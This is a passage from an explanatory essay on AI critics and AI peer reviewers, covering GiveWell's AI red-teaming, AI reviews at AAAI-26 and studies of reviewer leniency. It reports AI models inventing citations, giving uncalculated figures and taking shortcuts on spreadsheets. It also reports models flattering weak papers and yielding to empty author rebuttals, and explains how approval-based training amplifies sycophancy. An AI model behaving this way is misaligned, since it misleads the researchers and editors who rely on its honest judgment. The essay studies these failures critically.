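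| Local malaria parasites may not match the vaccine | Results to claim | The vaccine's effect, now or later |

The last four would change a number in GiveWell's model but not its reasoning. The first two are more fundamental because they question what caused the improvement.

The malnutrition critique is about regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again on discharge. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and weighing errors, so some of the children who weighed least at admission would weigh more the next time even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate and began exploring other ways to model the treatment's effect.

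That is a valuable result, but the fault is an internal error. GiveWell made a causal claim from before-and-after measurements, as the reading-app company did without a comparison group. A statistician could raise the same objection to any study of this design.

The housing critique is closer to a framework challenge, although GiveWell had to develop much of it. The idea that better housing explains the fall in malaria has limited force against an estimate based largely on randomised trials. Those trials compared people with and without nets over the same period, so better housing can't account for the difference between them. But 18 of the 23 studies in the analysis GiveWell relies on took place before 2000. Houses, mosquito species and habits have changed since then. People with electricity, for example, go to bed later. GiveWell is assuming that nets still work about as well as they did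 in the trials.

If that assumption is false, it isn't clear which way the estimate should move. In GiveWell's example, a net cuts bites from 12 a night to 3 in a poor house, and from 3 to none in a better one. The net prevents more bites in the poor house but gives complete protection only in the better one. GiveWell's researchers planned to check whether their general adjustment for differences between trials and current conditions was large enough.

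None of the six new critiques challenged a measure or the choice of research question, but two of the 11 known ones came closer. One was that laboratory tests of a net's insecticide may not predict how well the net prevents malaria, the same kind of doubt as the one about extra heartbeats and deaths. The other was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water.

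GiveWell's human team had gone further in 2023. It asked, for instance, whether adding vitamin A to food might be a better way to reach some regions than the supplement campaigns GiveWell was funding. It also found that GiveWell had relied on trials about 30 years old to assume that only 5 percent of people would get bed nets without a campaign. The team's first guess was that routine distribution in the Democratic Republic of the Congo might reach 25 to 50 percent of children under three, which would lower the programme's cost-effectiveness by 15 to 30 percent. These findings show that there were deeper assumptions to question, but not that people are better critics per hour, since a team with hundreds of hours ought to find more than a model whose output gets an hour's attention.

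### Invented evidence

The objection about piped water cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. When GiveWell's staff asked for details, the model couldn't substantiate them, and a quick search found no such groups. The warning about substandard syphilis drugs cited World Health Organization procurement alerts that also seem not to exist. GiveWell still thought both concerns were plausible enough to investigate.

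Two of the critiques were good leads, but the evidence they cited was made up, which made them hard to use. The reviewer had to discard the evidence, keep the concern and look for real grounds for it. A researcher who trusted the citations would have been misled, but rejecting every critique with a false citation would have meant losing both leads.

The AI critics also gave unreliable numbers. They would write that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" with no calculation behind it. Phillips said that GiveWell's most complex models often have more than 1,500 lines over ten or more tabs, and that when he tried to have Claude Code convert them into databases, it took shortcuts or ran out of room. The critics also criticized data sources that GiveWell doesn't use. Asking the AI to filter its own critiques did not help.

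In Phillips's experience, requiring full citations from the start made the critiques worse, perhaps because the prompt already contained so many instructions. His colleagues instead asked for sources afterwards, and only for critiques they found credible. He expected newer models to be better at producing critiques and citations together.

### Why it helped least where GiveWell knew most

The AI's literature summary on syphilis included studies GiveWell's researchers hadn't seen, but their later review found others the AI had missed. The AI rarely raised anything the researchers hadn't already considered about bed nets, one of GiveWell's most thoroughly researched programmes.

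Phillips thinks this is because the models are much better at finding and summarising information than at original thought. He adopted a commenter's nickname for them, "SuperGoogle". They research a topic and look for places where GiveWell's report differs from the published literature. That works if there is a large literature that GiveWell hasn't read. It works badly on bed nets, because GiveWell has already read the literature, and on malaria vaccines, because there is less to read.

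If he is right, the AI mostly raised doubts that other people already had but the researchers had not yet encountered. That is useful, and it would have been enough for the heart-drug pilot. But the housing critique is a partial exception, because it came from the area where GiveWell had the least to learn.

In its description of a podcast episode recorded in August 2026, GiveWell reported "more limited success" using AI to criticise its research than using it to find errors. It said an AI model it had developed, under human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff used to find through tedious review, which frees some of their time for other work.

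One likely reason is that the two tools affect researchers' workloads differently. Staff were already checking the spreadsheets, so an error-checker takes over existing work, and someone can confirm a wrong formula quickly. The critic adds work, because staff weren't already spending time each week reading speculative objections to bed nets, and each objection that survives this reading needs more work. Phillips had predicted that a first pass with an AI critic would be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. GiveWell's August statement is lukewarm by comparison, though a tool that takes 75 minutes can be worth using even if it isn't a great success.

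### Was the workflow to blame?

A developer replied to GiveWell in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time. "The model is fine. The pipeline isn't", the developer wrote, and built a replacement in six stages:

1. A decomposer splits the topic into separate lines of inquiry.
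2. An investigator works on each line. It receives a note on what data GiveWell uses, which adjustments it already makes and what to leave alone.
3. A verifier checks every citation and factual claim.
4. A quantifier runs code on GiveWell's actual spreadsheet, to show which figure a critique would move and by how much.
5. A pair of agents challenges whatever is left.
6. A synthesizer writes the report.

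Each stage addresses a failure that GiveWell had described. Separating the second and third stages is probably the best idea in the design, because the agent that raises an objection has no need to invent support for it. The first full run, on water chlorination, cost about $30. The developer reported no invented evidence and a "signal rate" of about 90 percent (28 of 31 critiques survived), and compared this with GiveWell's 15 to 30 percent.

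Those percentages measure different things. GiveWell's is the share of critiques that its researchers considered useful, while the developer's is the share that the pipeline's own agents let through, and the post concedes that the filters may be too permissive. It classes only seven findings as both new and at least moderately important. Seven out of 31 is 23 percent, within GiveWell's range. One of the seven, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine, had also appeared in GiveWell's original AI output, without a verified citation.

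One reader asked whether GiveWell's published results could have leaked into the new system. The developer answered that the model's training data ended too early to include them, and that the verifier had not used GiveWell as a source. Another reader pointed out that GiveWell's baseline came from ChatGPT while the pipeline used Claude, so the choice of model might explain the difference in results. The developer replied that any decent model would have produced the same result, but reported no test of this. Running GiveWell's prompt on Claude and the pipeline on ChatGPT would have partly tested it.

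The limited evidence suggests that both the model and the workflow matter. GiveWell's impression that the useful share had doubled came from trying newer models. But Phillips also told the developer, without giving figures, that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, mostly of agents playing different critics, and that it performs better than the original. In January GiveWell had guessed that a more complicated workflow would bring only marginal gains, so its view has moved towards the developer's.

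The quantifier could put framework challenges at a disadvantage. The spreadsheet has a cell for how quickly families stop using chlorine, but it may have none for the objection that the programme delays piped water, because that is an objection to the spreadsheet's structure. A pipeline that requires every critique to change an existing figure will favour the kind of criticism that GiveWell was already mostly getting.

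### A review for every paper at a conference

The largest deployment was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. GPT-5 produced them all in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

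The system examined each paper in five stages, which covered its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. "Story" meant how the problem was framed, what gap the paper was meant to fill and whether the evidence supported its main argument. The model could run code to check the evaluations and correctness, and search the web to assess significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

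Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating statements about a single review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the reader had not considered (0.61) and making suggestions on research design (0.49). But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

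The survey was voluntary, and the overall averages for human and AI reviews come from different mixes of respondents. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but 29 percent of those about AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues analysed the groups separately and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20 percent did not. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper, and 55.6 percent said it had not.

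Some respondents also left comments. Their most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking. These complaints came from people who had just used the reviews on live submissions, and they fit the lower share of conceptual criticism that Yang and colleagues found in AI reviews.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system separately by planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared a single prompt with the stage dedicated to each kind of error and with the final review:

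| Kind of planted error | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

With a single prompt, the model was worst at detecting the two kinds of error closest to a paper's framework. Giving it a separate stage for each kind roughly doubled its detection rate, so the weakness came largely from not being told to look for them. The final review then left out some of the significance errors that the dedicated stage had found. Agents in earlier systems also noticed problems that were left out of the review.

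The figures for significance are less reliable than the others. Two people who inspected a sample of the planted errors agreed that five of the six story errors were worth raising in a review, but only three of the seven significance errors. The significance stage also only compared a paper with related work from leading venues, with instructions to ignore anything that had not passed peer review. This comparison can show that an idea is old, but it isn't designed to assess whether the problem was worth solving, and it excludes the places where new doubts about a field are likely to appear first.

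### A public website

OpenAIReview is a free tool from a University of Chicago lab. It can use OpenAI's models but has no other connection to the company. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims so it can detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it on planted errors, then studied what happened when they opened it to the public.

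With GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6 percent of the planted errors, compared with 59.8 percent for the same model with a single prompt. Pooling the findings of six models raised this to 83.3 percent. The breakdown by type is more surprising:

| Kind of planted error | Caught by OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 85% |
| False claims | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70% |
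| Small changes to the mathematics | 47% |

In most other planted-flaw tests, AI reviewers did better on local errors than on faulty reasoning, but here they did better on faulty reasoning. The experimental errors included reversed causes and effects, which several larger systems had mostly missed in ProReviewer's test. So a strong current model, made to read slowly, can catch many of the reasoning errors that earlier ones missed. But an LLM wrote these errors and was told to explain how a careful reader could verify each one from the paper alone, which would rule out an assumption that the whole field shares.

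Nguyen and colleagues also compared comments from three AI systems with the official human reviews of 70 papers. Human reviewers wrote 39 percent of all the comments but 80 percent of those grouped under novelty and the paper as a whole. They raised an average of about nine concerns per paper that none of the AI systems mentioned, on matters such as scope, novelty and motivation.

The public version ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the 71.6 percent does not describe what its users saw. Over thirteen weeks it produced 1,360 reviews containing 27,587 comments. Users could vote each comment up or down, and cast 407 votes up and 283 down. An LLM then sorted the unpopular comments by the probable reason for the vote:

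| Probable reason for a vote against | Comments |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 109 |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Trivial | 49 |
| Unreasonable demand for detail | 43 |
| The software misread the file | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Users could also mark a comment as resolved. They resolved 41 percent of the comments they had voted down but only 24 percent of those they had voted up, so some were evidently using the button to dismiss comments. This complicates Nguyen and colleagues' view that resolved comments are a promising sign that authors act on the reviews.

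### What user approval can show

Users' approval is reasonable evidence that they can understand an AI review and find something useful in it. Authors can also spot some bad comments, such as a complaint that their paper lacks an experiment it contains. If most users had hated these tools, that would have been informative.

It is much weaker evidence that the criticisms were right, partly because only 2.5 percent of OpenAIReview's comments received a vote. The share of all comments that were good could be anywhere from 1.5 percent, if every comment without a vote was bad, to 99 percent, if every one was good. The votes can't narrow this range unless the comments people voted on resemble the rest.

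The votes also came from people whose own work was being criticized, and a bigger sample would not fix that. An author who takes an assumption for granted will tend to see a challenge to it as a mistake. The investigators in the heart-drug pilot could have answered a complaint about their 70 percent cut-off by adding a sentence. But a doubt about whether suppressing extra beats saves lives would have threatened the reason for the study, so they could easily have rejected it, as happened with the 63 comments that were correct but dismissed. GiveWell's researchers were also judging criticism of their own work, and some of the 85 percent they set aside may have been better than they thought.

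NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planned an experiment in 2026 in which the senior members who assess reviews would not know what guidance the reviewers had received on using an LLM. This blinding would remove one source of bias, but the assessors could still share the field's assumptions.

A review can be rated useful because it pleases the reader, but it is less likely to change a decision that way. The closest either large deployment came to measuring changed decisions is AAAI's 13.8 percent, far below the 54 percent who found the reviews useful. GiveWell did more to measure how its human red team affected decisions. It forecast that the team's findings would lead to between $5 million and $40 million in grants it would not otherwise have made, and would prevent a similar amount in other grants, out of about $325 million that year. The team had also found that GiveWell had too little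 contact with outside experts. GiveWell's later follow-up, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, reports that increasing this contact helped it avoid about $4 million in grants. GiveWell has published no such figure for its AI critics.

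## When does an AI reviewer flatter or give way?

AI reviewers tend to be most lenient, relative to human reviewers, when a paper is weak, and some judge papers less accurately after an author argues back. This varies a lot between models, and some of the newest give lower scores than human reviewers do. AI reviewers also seem to underrate papers that expose a problem, as many papers that challenge a framework do.

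Sycophancy is a model's tendency to praise, agree or give way because doing so pleases people, whether or not the evidence supports it. A sycophantic reviewer may inflate the score, offer empty praise, accept the author's framing, or give way when the author objects.

### How training on approval can cause it

Developers often train LLMs partly on human approval, much as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, using a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This works well if people choose the more accurate answer, but they can prefer a kind one because it is pleasant to read, especially when checking the facts would take an hour.

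If human raters slightly prefer kind reviews, an LLM trained on their choices can become much more biased towards kindness than they are. Suppose people compare a kind review with an accurate one for each of 100 weak papers, and choose the kind one 55 times. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score kindness slightly higher. An LLM that maximises this score will write the kind review every time, not 55 percent of the time. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can change a model, which weakens the effect, but the reward model still scores kindness higher.

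*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which LLMs favoured answers that matched a user's stated beliefs over true ones. In its own tests, LLMs judged research plans, and a base version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B behaved much like the version tuned to follow instructions. This suggests that instruction tuning does not fully explain the models' leniency, some of which may come from the text they initially learn from.

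Researchers can test an AI reviewer for sycophancy by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the author's name or the tone of a reply, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This gives better evidence than a high score for a flawed paper, because the reviewer may have missed the flaw.

### Inflated scores

In the largest study of leniency, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They counted a review as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that an LLM had written more than 15 percent of it. They estimated the quality of each ICLR paper from the rating in one human review, which they left out of the comparison. When that rating was 3 or lower out of 10, LLM-assisted reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. For better papers,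 the gap almost disappeared.

Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak submissions in general. Papers partly written by LLMs were more common among the weak submissions, which mostly explained why these reviewers had at first seemed to favour them.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who use an LLM for part of a review may be busier or less expert, and might have been lenient anyway. So the researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It rated almost all ICLR papers between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. Its ratings of papers written without much LLM help averaged 1.6 points above the human ratings. LLM-assisted reviews distinguished strong papers from weak ones better than GPT-4o's own reviews did, so the people using the models probably corrected some of this.

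GPT-4o was not lenient at every task. When the researchers gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision, it accepted 19 percent, while the conference had accepted 47 percent.

Newer models can be harsh reviewers too. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models released in 2026 review ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference decided on them. Ratings of 3 or 4 on a four-point scale favoured acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave these ratings to 82 percent of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave them to 12 percent, compared with 31 percent for human reviews of the same papers. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. A conference that set its acceptance threshold using one version would get very different results from the next.

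A model that gives low scores does not necessarily judge well, though. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise. Scores this close together hide differences between papers that a model can partly detect. When Guo tested models on papers with known decisions, GPT-6 Astra's ratings placed an accepted paper above a rejected one 51 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Its estimates of each paper's percentile among all submissions did so 72 percent of the time. An editor who wants a number from an AI reviewer should therefore probably ask for a percentile.

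### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

Ho and colleagues tested how much an LLM's verdict on a research plan depends on the prompt. They took 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and labelled each plan sound or unsound using the original reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve LLMs then judged the plans with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, while the strict one instructed them to assume low soundness unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong and well justified.

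| | Unsound plans rejected, standard | Sound plans approved, standard | Unsound plans rejected, strict | Sound plans approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74 percent of the unsound plans. The strict prompt cut this to 20 percent, but mostly by making the models reject sound and unsound plans alike more often. It hardly improved their ability to tell the two apart. The average of their success rates at approving sound plans and rejecting unsound ones was about 59 percent with the standard prompt and 58 percent with the strict one, where guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its average rose from 63 to 69 percent. GPT-5.4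 did best of the twelve models with the standard prompt, but rejected every plan with the strict one.

The labels are imperfect because the original reviewers had seen the results, so the researchers asked twelve experts to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 65 percent of the plans that the experts considered unsound.

GPT-5.4 did notice gross faults. Its approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent after the researchers planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound plans. It seems to be lenient about subtler problems, which makes it less useful for finding framework assumptions.

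### Praise without content

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., August 2026) compared human reviews with those of Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5. All three models gave ICLR papers higher average scores than human reviewers did. The researchers also searched the reviews for stock phrases such as "highly recommend", "well-written" and "significant contribution".

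| Reviewer | ICLR reviews with a stock phrase | *Nature Communications* reviews with one | Weaknesses listed per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 97% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42% | 71% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Human reviewers | 23% | 21% | 2.3 |

The AI reviews were much longer, so they had more chances to include one of these phrases. But length can't be the main explanation, since GPT-5 wrote the longest reviews and used the phrases least of the three models.

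Llama's review of one *Nature Communications* paper ended with 64 short sentences of praise. They included a prediction that the study "will improve clinical practice", and none cited any evidence. Four of its other 30 reviews for the journal ended similarly. Fichtl and colleagues class this as a generation failure, because the model tended to repeat itself in long outputs. The 64 sentences are therefore weak evidence that the model tends to flatter, although the failure doesn't explain why it repeated praise in particular.

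The journal had accepted all 31 papers, so Llama was right to call this one suitable for publication, but the same sentence would have fit any of the others. Such general praise can also distort an evaluation. When the researchers matched the strengths listed by AI and human reviewers, one broad compliment from Llama counted as a match for six specific human observations, so they decided to compare only weaknesses.

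### Accepting the author's framing

Authors argue for their own papers, and a reviewer can mistake the argument for evidence. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MMReview*, using points from human reviews of 240 papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite strengths as weaknesses and weaknesses as strengths, so that "the paper is clearly written" became "the paper is unclear", and people checked the results. The researchers then asked 21 models whether each reversed point was true of the paper.

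The models were worse at rejecting invented strengths than invented weaknesses. Among the five largest models, the average error was 3.36 for strengths and 1.41 for weaknesses. Twenty of the 21 models showed the same pattern, and the other had no error on either.

For the reading-app study, an invented strength might be that the speed test measures comprehension well. A reviewer that agrees has approved a framework assumption because somebody stated it positively. Models may also agree for reasons other than sycophancy. Papers describe their own merits, so a model can usually find text that supports an invented strength, while an invented weakness often contradicts the paper. Some of the human reviewers' complaints may also have been wrong, in which case the reversed version was true. Seven models had the same error of 2.99 on invented strengths, which suggests that they gave nearly the same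 answer every time without weighing each claim. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Papers that report bad news

A preference for positive claims could also harm papers whose main message is negative. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found signs of this in a simulated conference, which they later updated with 2026 models. They started with 100 human-written ICLR papers, ten on each of ten topics, and a matching set written by LLMs. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, then reconsidered after a simulated author replied. An AI area chair then weighed the reviews and added its own rating. A paper needed an average of 6 out of 10 for acceptance. The researchers revised rejected papers based on the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds.

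Most of the human-written papers that still had low scores at the end were about limitations or risks. They included diagnoses of how models fail, audits of bias and fairness, and studies of ways around models' safety rules. Their average score from GPT-5.5 fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions. By contrast, the first revision raised the scores of rejected human-written papers in general by about 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored the limitation papers lower at the end than at the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them higher scores than the other two models did, and its average passed the acceptance line in two rounds.

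Li and colleagues looked up the scores that human reviewers had given these papers at ICLR. The averages ranged from 4.5 to 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of the papers. This is weak evidence by itself, because human reviewers didn't much like some of the papers, and the researchers had chosen the papers because their AI scores stayed low. For a better comparison, they paired each limitation paper with one that proposed a new method and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini both scored the limitation papers 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek scored them 0.313 lower.

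The papers' tone may be partly responsible. AI reviewers gave human-written papers lower scores as their abstracts used more negative words. LLM-written papers kept a positive tone even when they used such words, and their scores rose. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to give positive responses caused the lower scores, but they didn't test this.

A half-point penalty is modest, but it matters for a paper that challenges a framework. Such a paper has to argue that something the field relies on may be wrong, and its main result is often a failure. In the 1980s, an AI reviewer with this bias might have received one paper reporting that a drug suppressed extra heartbeats and another arguing that suppressing them might not save lives. If a journal used the reviewer's scores to decide which papers its editors read, the penalty could have kept the second one from them. An AI reviewer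 that seldom questions frameworks would then also be keeping editors from seeing the work of people who do. Authors could try to avoid the penalty by making their conclusions sound more positive, but that might well weaken the challenge.

### When the author argues back

A reviewer can be right to change their mind. Reviewers misread papers, which is why authors reply to reviews, and a good reply should raise the score. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that the overall score changed in 29.7 percent of reviews after the author's reply, mostly by half a point. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), replies that clarified a point with evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague defences. The other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted who would change their score, so human reviewers don't respond to evidence alone.

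AI reviewers can become less accurate after an author's reply. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had the open model gpt-oss-120b review 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions in several roles. A separate agent wrote the author's reply, and the reviewers could then respond. The F1 score, which measured how well the verdicts matched the conference's accept or reject decisions, fell from 69.9 to 63.8 for a reviewer focused on theory, from 70.5 to 61.9 for one focused on clarity, and from 64.8 to 59.7 for one focused on experiments. It also fell for all three when the reviewers had a summary of related literature.

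The conference made its decisions after the real authors had replied, so a reply that cleared up misunderstandings should have brought the AI verdicts closer to those decisions. The drop in F1 score would be expected if the AI reviewers gave way too easily. But the score doesn't show whether they became too kind or too harsh, and the AI-written replies may have been worse than the real ones. Authors can also exploit this tendency. In tests reported in *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers yielded to confident replies that offered no evidence.

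A proper test would give the same reviewer sound replies and empty ones, and compare the changes in score:

response to content = rise after a sound reply − rise after an empty reply

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Reviewer | Rise after a sound reply | Rise after an empty reply | Response to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to almost anything | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weighs the evidence | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
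| Never changes its mind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two reviewers would look identical in a study that used only sound replies. None of the studies above made this comparison.

The two replies need to answer the same objection at the same length and with the same confidence, or the test will partly measure the effect of tone. Claude Opus 4.5's mistaken objection that projections of air pollution in China could be too low would make a good test case. A sound reply would point to the paper's correction for this, while an empty one would say that the projections are robust and follow best practice.

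When a reviewer challenges a study's framework, the empty reply will often be an appeal to custom, such as saying that suppressing extra heartbeats is an accepted end point. The test should also record whether the objection stays in the review, because a reviewer could drop it without changing the score.

### What might prevent it

**Asking for the case against first.** A developer could make the model write the best case against a paper before it says anything positive. None of these studies tested that order, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. The strict prompt used by Ho and colleagues mainly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Gao and colleagues compared scores that models gave straight away with scores they gave after setting out a paper's strengths and weaknesses. For the largest models, the average distance from the human score fell only from 3.48 to 3.45 points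 on a ten-point scale. Writing the case against may still produce useful objections, but there is little reason to expect it to make the score more accurate.

**Hiding the author's stance.** *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related measure, hiding the author's identity. GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten papers thousands of times, either with invented names and real universities attached or with no author shown. Showing an author lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The text was the same each time, so this is clearer evidence of bias than a high score would be. It doesn't show that the stricter reviews were more accurate, because a leading journal had already published all ten papers.

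Hiding the author's beliefs is harder, because they appear throughout the paper. Guo came close by removing the scores and recommendations from Claude Opus 4.6's reviews of 22 papers and having the model rate each paper again from the stripped review, with or without the paper itself. The model favoured accepting 82 percent of the papers in its original reviews, 64 percent when it saw the stripped review with the paper, and 36 percent without it. Seeing the author's text evidently made the model's ratings more favourable, but some of that increase may have been deserved, because the text also shows the paper's merits.

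Neutral wording may be a better compromise. When GPT-6.1 Sol rated stripped reviews by two versions of Claude Opus, the gap between the versions was 35 points. It shrank to 24 after Guo had the reviews rewritten to keep every technical point and drop the evaluative language, so roughly a third of the gap seems to have come from tone. Developers could rewrite authors' replies in the same way before an AI reviewer reads them, which would make it easier to notice when a confident reply contains no evidence.

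Sahu and colleagues used a separate agent as a judge. It read all the reviews and the author's reply, checked the reviewers' claims against the paper, and discarded unsupported ones. Its decisions matched the conference's in 81.8 percent of cases, compared with 75.1 percent for a majority vote of the same reviewers. The study didn't test whether an empty reply from the author could sway the judge.

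Much of a first reviewer's leniency or harshness also carries over to the judge that reads its reviews. In Guo's test, GPT-6.1 Sol favoured accepting 35 to 38 percent of 79 papers when it read Claude Opus 4.6's stripped reviews, but only 1 percent of the same papers when it read those by Opus 5.5.

The judge should probably be a fresh copy of the model that has taken no part in the exchange. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a study of LLMs checking technical work, found that reviews improved when the reviewer couldn't see how the work was produced, and got worse with a second round. Reviewers that saw the questions and answers from the first round sometimes began criticising the author's answers instead of the work. The paper recommends reviewing once and using any remaining computing power to run independent reviews in parallel.

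## When is an objection only for show?

An objection is only for show if the author could accept it fully and still have no reason to change anything important. Such an objection can still be true. For example, "The sample may not represent the wider population" is true of nearly every study of people, so a reviewer can write it without reading the paper.

### Why a request for objections always succeeds

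AI reviewers raise objections for show partly because their instructions require them to object. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave models reviewing conference papers a prompt that required a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating, with no section left out, so even a flawless paper would get a list of weaknesses. GiveWell's prompt asked for 20 to 30 critiques of each programme, regardless of how many good ones there were. Training that penalises false alarms too little has the same effect.

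The fact that such a reviewer has objected is therefore poor evidence that anything is wrong. In terms of odds:

odds of a problem after the objection = odds before × (share of papers with the problem that get the objection ÷ share of papers without it that get the objection)

Suppose one paper in five has a serious problem with its sample. One reviewer questions the sample in 90 percent of the papers with the problem and 90 percent of those without it, so an editor learns nothing about the sample from the objection. A second reviewer questions it in 60 percent of the papers with the problem and 10 percent of the rest. This reviewer misses more bad samples, but is six times as likely to object when the problem is present. An objection from this reviewer therefore raises the odds of a problem from 1:4 to 6:4, or from a 20 percent chance to 60 percent.

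Empty objections can sound rigorous. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) describes guest-editing a paper with solid statistics and doubtful theory. Nesseler chose two reviewers who knew the theory well. The first wrote almost entirely about method, complaining about the power analysis (whether the sample was large enough to detect the effect), proposing a different statistical model and suggesting that an LLM recategorise the data. The second made a few remarks on theory but also concentrated on the statistics. Both wanted more on ethics, although the paper already had a full paragraph on it, and both recommended rejection.

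Nesseler suspected that AI had written much of both reports but couldn't prove it, and stepped down when the chief editor said to treat the reports as genuine. Nesseler thought the statistical suggestions were basically fine. But the paper was already full of similar checks, so adding more would have made it longer without addressing its weak point.

Asking for deeper criticism may not solve the problem, since the expert prompt that Yang and colleagues tried changed how a model argued more than what it criticised. Asking the model to check something may work better. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review 165 conference submissions. They detected 12.1 percent of the verified errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2 percent, still a poor result, after Alharbi added one sentence telling them to verify.

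### Three tests

A reader can put three questions to any objection:

1. Would it fit another paper unchanged?
2. If it were right, would the conclusion change?
3. Does it say what observation would settle it?

Here are two objections to the heart-drug pilot. The first is invented, and the second is a shorter version of the earlier illustrative comment.

> *Empty.* The authors should discuss the generalisability of their findings more fully and consider whether the results are robust over a longer follow-up.

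> *Substantial.* Earlier trials of such drugs found no significant survival benefit, so a placebo-controlled trial should count deaths before doctors treat people without symptoms.

| Test | Empty objection | Substantial objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fits another paper unchanged? | Yes, including a study of a diet or a reading app | No, it would make no sense for a trial that had counted deaths |
| Would the conclusion change? | Nobody can tell, because it doesn't say which patients might differ or how | Yes, the case for treating these patients would collapse |
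| Says what would settle it? | No | Yes, the number of deaths on the drug and on placebo |

The investigators could have satisfied the first reviewer with an extra paragraph. The second objection took a trial with about 1,500 patients to answer.

All three tests need some care. The first could lead a reader to wrongly dismiss a standard objection that happens to apply. An objection fails this test only if it would be just as apt for papers that don't have the problem. GiveWell's critic pointed out that malnourished children would gain some weight without treatment. That objection would fit any study that weighs such children before and after a programme, but it passes the test because it wouldn't fit a study with an untreated comparison group.

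For the second test, "conclusion" has to include what people will do with the result, because the substantial objection would not have changed the pilot's own conclusion.

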